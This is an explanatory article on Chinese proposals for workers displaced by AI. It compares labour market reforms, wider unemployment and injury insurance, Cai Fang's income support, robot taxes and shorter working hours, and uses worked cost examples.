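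Even this may mean retraining repeatedly. Shweta Ratanpura, who won a bronze medal in graphic design at WorldSkills in 2019, told the seminar that AI now finishes in minutes work that used to take between an hour and a week. Ratanpura took a master's degree in human–computer interaction and became an interface designer. Guo notes that few people have such an opportunity, and AI may soon affect interface design too.

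Training also cannot create vacancies by itself. If an employer has six posts and ten applicants, teaching all ten to use AI still leaves four without a job, and raises the standard that the other six must meet. Most people in the Tencent–Fudan survey feared something close to this. Training can raise employment if it fills posts that would otherwise stay empty, or makes firms productive enough to hire more people, so Lai's proposals on skills depend heavily on the other half of his article, which is about creating jobs.

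## What would he do for people who lose or change jobs?

Lai would make it easier to move between regions and kinds of employment, and he would extend unemployment and injury insurance to more people. He proposes this in *增进劳动力市场发展的平衡性*, a 2023 article on making the development of China's labour market more balanced. These are general labour market reforms, and the article mentions AI only in passing. A search found nothing by Lai devoted to social security.

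### A labour market in several parts

In the youth employment article, Lai partly blamed graduate unemployment on labour market segmentation, the split between primary and secondary jobs. Here he describes three such divisions in China. The first is between regions. Average pay at larger firms in 2022 was over 100,000 yuan a year in the east but 73,000 in the central provinces. The second is between city and countryside. Agriculture employed 24 per cent of workers but produced 7 per cent of GDP, so a farm worker produced about a quarter as much as other workers.

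The third division is within the cities, between formal and informal workers. Formal employees have contracts, social insurance and some prospect of promotion. Most informal workers have no formal contract, and few have unemployment or injury insurance. Many rural migrants and most couriers and ride-hailing drivers are informal workers. Lai expects AI to push more people into informal work. A search of his work found no other predictions about AI and jobs, except in the passage on factories in his youth employment article.

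Lai thinks these gaps also draw skilled people into the wrong sector. He distinguishes a competitive sector, which does more for innovation, from a non-competitive one, which pays better. Engineers and scientists reasonably choose the better pay, so the economy loses some of what they could have invented. Other applicants also hold out for the wages of the best jobs, although there are few such jobs. Lai considers this one reason urban unemployment among 16- to 24-year-olds passed 20 per cent at one point in 2023.

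Household registration (hukou) ties many public services and benefits to a person's registered place of residence. Lai writes that the open barriers to movement, chiefly hukou, have "basically" gone, but that hidden ones remain, which he does not list. Cai, in *How to View the Impact of AI on Employment?* (2024), treats hukou as far more urgent and would give the highest priority to reforming it for the sake of migrants' children, many of whom grow up apart from their parents.

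### Four reforms and one sorter

Lai's first reform would link schooling, employment services, social security and health care in cities to where people actually live, and distribute public resources accordingly. The second would create more good jobs through the employment-first policy, with fiscal and monetary support for the small firms that employ most informal workers. The third would increase public spending on education for people in the weaker parts of the labour market. Lai also asks for better digital skills among graduates, which he left out of the youth employment article. The fourth would strengthen labour law and expand unemployment and injury insurance.

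Suppose one of the sorters in the invented warehouse is a migrant with an eight-year-old child. After the machines arrive, the only work the sorter can find nearby is delivering meals for 6,000 yuan a month. A factory in another city offers 7,500, but public schools there favour registered residents, and a private school costs 2,000 yuan a month. Moving would leave the family 500 yuan a month worse off, so the sorter delivers meals and the factory job stays unfilled. Under Lai's first reform, the child would get a public school place, and the family would be 1,500 yuan a month better off if they moved.

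Chen Bin (2025), in *中国式现代化进程中的数字化转型与社会保障制度适应性改革*, cites data from the ride-hailing company Didi showing that 20.4 per cent of full-time drivers took up driving after losing a job. Of these, 41.1 per cent had worked in manufacturing. Cai adds that the people who get the new, more skilled jobs are usually not the ones who lost the old jobs.

Lai says less about how to find the factory job. He wants rural and urban workers to have equal access to employment services, and he notes that rural services fall short on vacancy information and training. Equal access would help the sorter hear about the factory, but it would not solve the school problem. Lai proposes no separate scheme for people who lose their jobs to machines. The unemployment buffer period in the October 2026 Opinions would at least give the sorter some warning.

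The first reform also has a cost that Lai does not estimate. The receiving city must build the schools and pay the teachers, and its registered residents may object to sharing them. Lai also says little about the privileged end of the market. Apart from proposing fairer conditions for private firms, he seeks to improve the worse jobs without changing the advantages of the non-competitive sector.

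### Insurance without a steady employer

Unemployment insurance collects a small share of wages from employers and workers and pays a benefit to members who lose their jobs. China's scheme had 240 million members at the end of 2022 and paid 88.7 billion yuan to 10.58 million people that year, or about 8,400 yuan each. According to a 2023 commentary from Peking University, it covered 49.1 per cent of urban workers in 2021, but these were mostly employees of established firms and public institutions, who rarely lose their jobs. Migrants on contracts often did not belong, and people in flexible employment could not join.

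Lai's proposal to widen the scheme would correct this, but he does not explain who would pay. The government has cut the contribution rate from 3 per cent of wages to 1 per cent since 2015, and by 2021 the fund was running a deficit of 4 billion yuan. At 1 per cent, contributions for a worker earning 6,000 yuan a month come to 720 yuan a year. With a benefit of 2,000 yuan a month for six months, the scheme would break even if 6 per cent of members claimed each year. If 12 per cent of couriers claimed, their contributions would cover half the cost.

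It is also hard to say when a courier is unemployed. Yu Shu (2025), in *面向数字经济的失业保险适应性变革*, points out that unemployment insurance is based on the assumptions that people either have a job or don't, and that jobs return when the economy recovers. A courier whose orders fall by half is neither clearly employed nor clearly unemployed. Chen would use electronic payment records to detect a fall in income and start temporary support automatically. Support would start quickly, but a courier could trigger it by taking fewer orders or by moving to work that leaves no record.

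Another weakness is the duration of benefits, which Chen puts at 6 to 12 months on average, compared with three to five years to change skills. Three to five years seems long for a short course like the technicians' training in the warehouse example, but reasonable for someone moving into a new profession. Lai does not discuss how long benefits should last.

Injury insurance is easier to extend, because an accident is easier to identify than a lack of work. *扎牢社会保障安全网* (Qing Lianbin, 2023) describes a pilot for platform workers that the labour ministry started in January 2022, more than a year before Lai's article. The scheme charges contributions on each order, so workers do not need a long-term contract with one employer. Lai's call for wider injury cover therefore supports a policy that the government was already trying.

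His list omits pensions, even though he wants wider social security in general. Han Junling (2025), in *数字时代灵活就业人员社会保险权益的法律保障*, explains that China's roughly 200 million flexible workers do not have to join social insurance, and wants the law to guarantee them the right to join on fair terms. That right may not be enough, because 36.5 per cent of the 1,888 platform workers in a survey Chen cites named inability to pay as the main obstacle. Chen favours subsidies, and eventually a tax in place of contributions, although this would raise the burden on high earners and platform companies, who would resist it.

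### Cai Fang's case for paying everyone

Cai starts from the harder case of a worker who does everything right and still cannot find a suitable job. In *人工智能时代的社会保障* (2025), Cai argues that AI makes it increasingly difficult for welfare offices to distinguish people who cannot find work from people who do not want it. Nobody knows which skills machines will take over next, so a displaced worker may sensibly spend a year retraining or wait to see which occupations survive. This can look like idleness to an official. Cai concludes that support should depend less on people proving why they are out of work.

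In June 2026, in the article that Pekingnology translated, Cai suggested how existing programmes could change:

- The minimum living allowance, which goes to poor households, would reach more people and pay more.
- The minimum wage would gradually approach a living wage, one high enough for a socially acceptable standard of living.
- The basic pension for urban and rural residents would no longer require contributions and would cover all older people equally.

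The allowance helps someone with no job, the living wage helps someone whose job pays too little, and the pension helps someone who spent 20 years moving between platforms and never built up a contribution record. Cai draws on universal basic income, an unconditional payment to everyone, but does not recommend adopting it in full.

The living wage is the weakest of the three for this purpose. It raises the cost of employing people, and Cai has argued elsewhere that cheaper labour would give firms less reason to replace workers. A courier who counts as self-employed also might not receive it.

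The cost would be large. Government social spending was 17.8 per cent of China's GDP in 2020. By Cai's figures, reaching the average for countries with incomes per person of 12,000 to 30,000 dollars would take another 7.3 per cent of GDP every year. Cai would fund some of this by cutting physical investment and borrow the rest against the higher productivity expected from AI, arguing that healthier and better educated descendants will be able to repay it. Cai admits that economists long had good reasons to fear such borrowing. The borrowing would also pay off only if AI does raise productivity and the government can collect a share of the gains.

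### Taxing robots or shortening the week

One way to collect that share is a "robot tax", which would transfer some of companies' gains from AI to disadvantaged workers. Shan Zhiguang, a researcher at a think tank under the state planning agency, mentioned it in September 2025 as an idea scholars had suggested, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Must Prevent Mass Job Cuts From AI, Policy Adviser Says* (2025).

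In the warehouse example, automation saves the firm 1.4 million yuan a month in wages, not counting the cost of the machines. A tax of 10 per cent on that saving would give each of the 300 sorters 467 yuan a month. Replacing half their wages would take 64 per cent of the saving, and the firm might then decide not to automate. A robot tax could help pay for retraining, but it could not replace many people's incomes unless the productivity gains were much larger than in this example.

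Bai Junfei, Zhu Qiubo and Luo Li (2026), in *人工智能的自学习能力、就业冲击与法定工作时间*, object that a tax would slow innovation and drive investment to countries without one, so no country would go first. This is a serious problem for a factory that exports its goods, but less so for a warehouse, which has to be near its customers.

Bai and colleagues also reject basic income as too expensive, and fear that it would let employers push people out of work altogether. Their alternative is to shorten statutory working hours and divide the remaining work among more people. They show that firms will not necessarily hire, because they can also pay existing staff for overtime. By their formula, hiring is cheaper when

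fixed cost per employee < statutory hours × (overtime rate − 1) × hourly wage

The fixed cost includes recruitment, training and social insurance. Suppose a firm pays 100 workers 30 yuan an hour, the government cuts the working week from 40 hours to 32, and overtime pays one and a half times the normal wage.

| How the firm keeps 4,000 hours of work a week | Wages per week | Fixed costs |
|---|---|---|
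| 100 workers with eight hours' overtime each | 132,000 yuan | For 100 people |
| 125 workers with no overtime | 120,000 yuan | For 125 people |

The firm hires 25 people if the fixed cost is below 480 yuan per worker per week. Above that, it pays overtime instead of hiring. Bai and colleagues therefore want higher overtime rates, strict limits on overtime and lower hiring costs.

They also want higher hourly pay, since few workers would accept losing a fifth of their income. To keep weekly pay at 1,200 yuan, the wage must rise to 37.50 yuan an hour, so 125 workers would cost 150,000 yuan a week, a quarter more than the firm paid before. Bai and colleagues welcome the pressure this puts on firms to develop AI, but that pressure also encourages firms to replace the workers the policy is meant to protect. Their argument is theoretical, and they call for empirical research before anyone designs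 a scheme. A shorter week would also do little for couriers, who have no fixed hours to cut.

### Will there be enough jobs?

Lai's reforms mostly help people get jobs, so they work best if the jobs exist, while Cai's income support would help even if they don't. Cai also wants much more training and better job matching, and Lai's wider unemployment insurance would also pay people between jobs.

Cai estimates past job destruction by subtracting the yearly change in urban employment from the official count of new urban jobs. On this measure, Chinese cities created 167 million jobs from 2012 to 2024 and lost 53 million. Cai calls this a rough balance and thinks a period when losses exceed gains is unavoidable. But cities created about three times as many jobs as they lost, and 20 million of the losses occurred in 2022, a year of pandemic lockdowns. The figures are poor evidence that technology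 is about to leave the country short of work, and Cai uses them only to show a general trend.

Bai and colleagues have a theoretical reason for pessimism. They start from the standard model, in which machines take over old tasks while new ones appear that people do better than machines. If both happen at the same speed, demand for labour rises because people move to work where their advantage is greater. But they assume that AI learns the new tasks faster than people do and soon performs them about as well or better, so new tasks no longer raise demand for labour. This conclusion rests on their assumption, as they do not measure how quickly AI is taking over new tasks in Chinese firms.

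Recent evidence on AI and jobs is mixed. ShanghaiTech researchers attribute about 21 million jobs, or 18.6 per cent of advertised posts, to the reorganisation of tasks, according to Yicai Global's *AI restructures China's labor market but job disappearance is false proposition*. Some of these posts may have replaced others rather than added to the total. The economist Eswar Prasad doubts that China's technology industries will create many jobs, PBS reports in *Workers in China worry over being replaced*. Zhang Dandan of Peking University told Caixin in *AI Is Freezing Entry-Level Hiring More Than Cutting Jobs* (2026) that employers are mainly hiring fewer beginners, not dismissing existing staff.

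If Zhang is right, unemployment insurance doesn't cover many of the people AI affects first, because a graduate who has never had a job has paid no contributions. Lai's plan would offer that graduate training and help finding a job, but no income.

The two approaches also carry different risks. If jobs are plentiful, generous income support costs more than necessary and may keep some people out of work. A displaced worker with only a placement service and 6 to 12 months of benefit runs out of money if jobs are scarce. The government could reduce both risks by automatically lengthening unemployment benefit whenever vacancies fall, and by offering a smaller allowance to first-time jobseekers.
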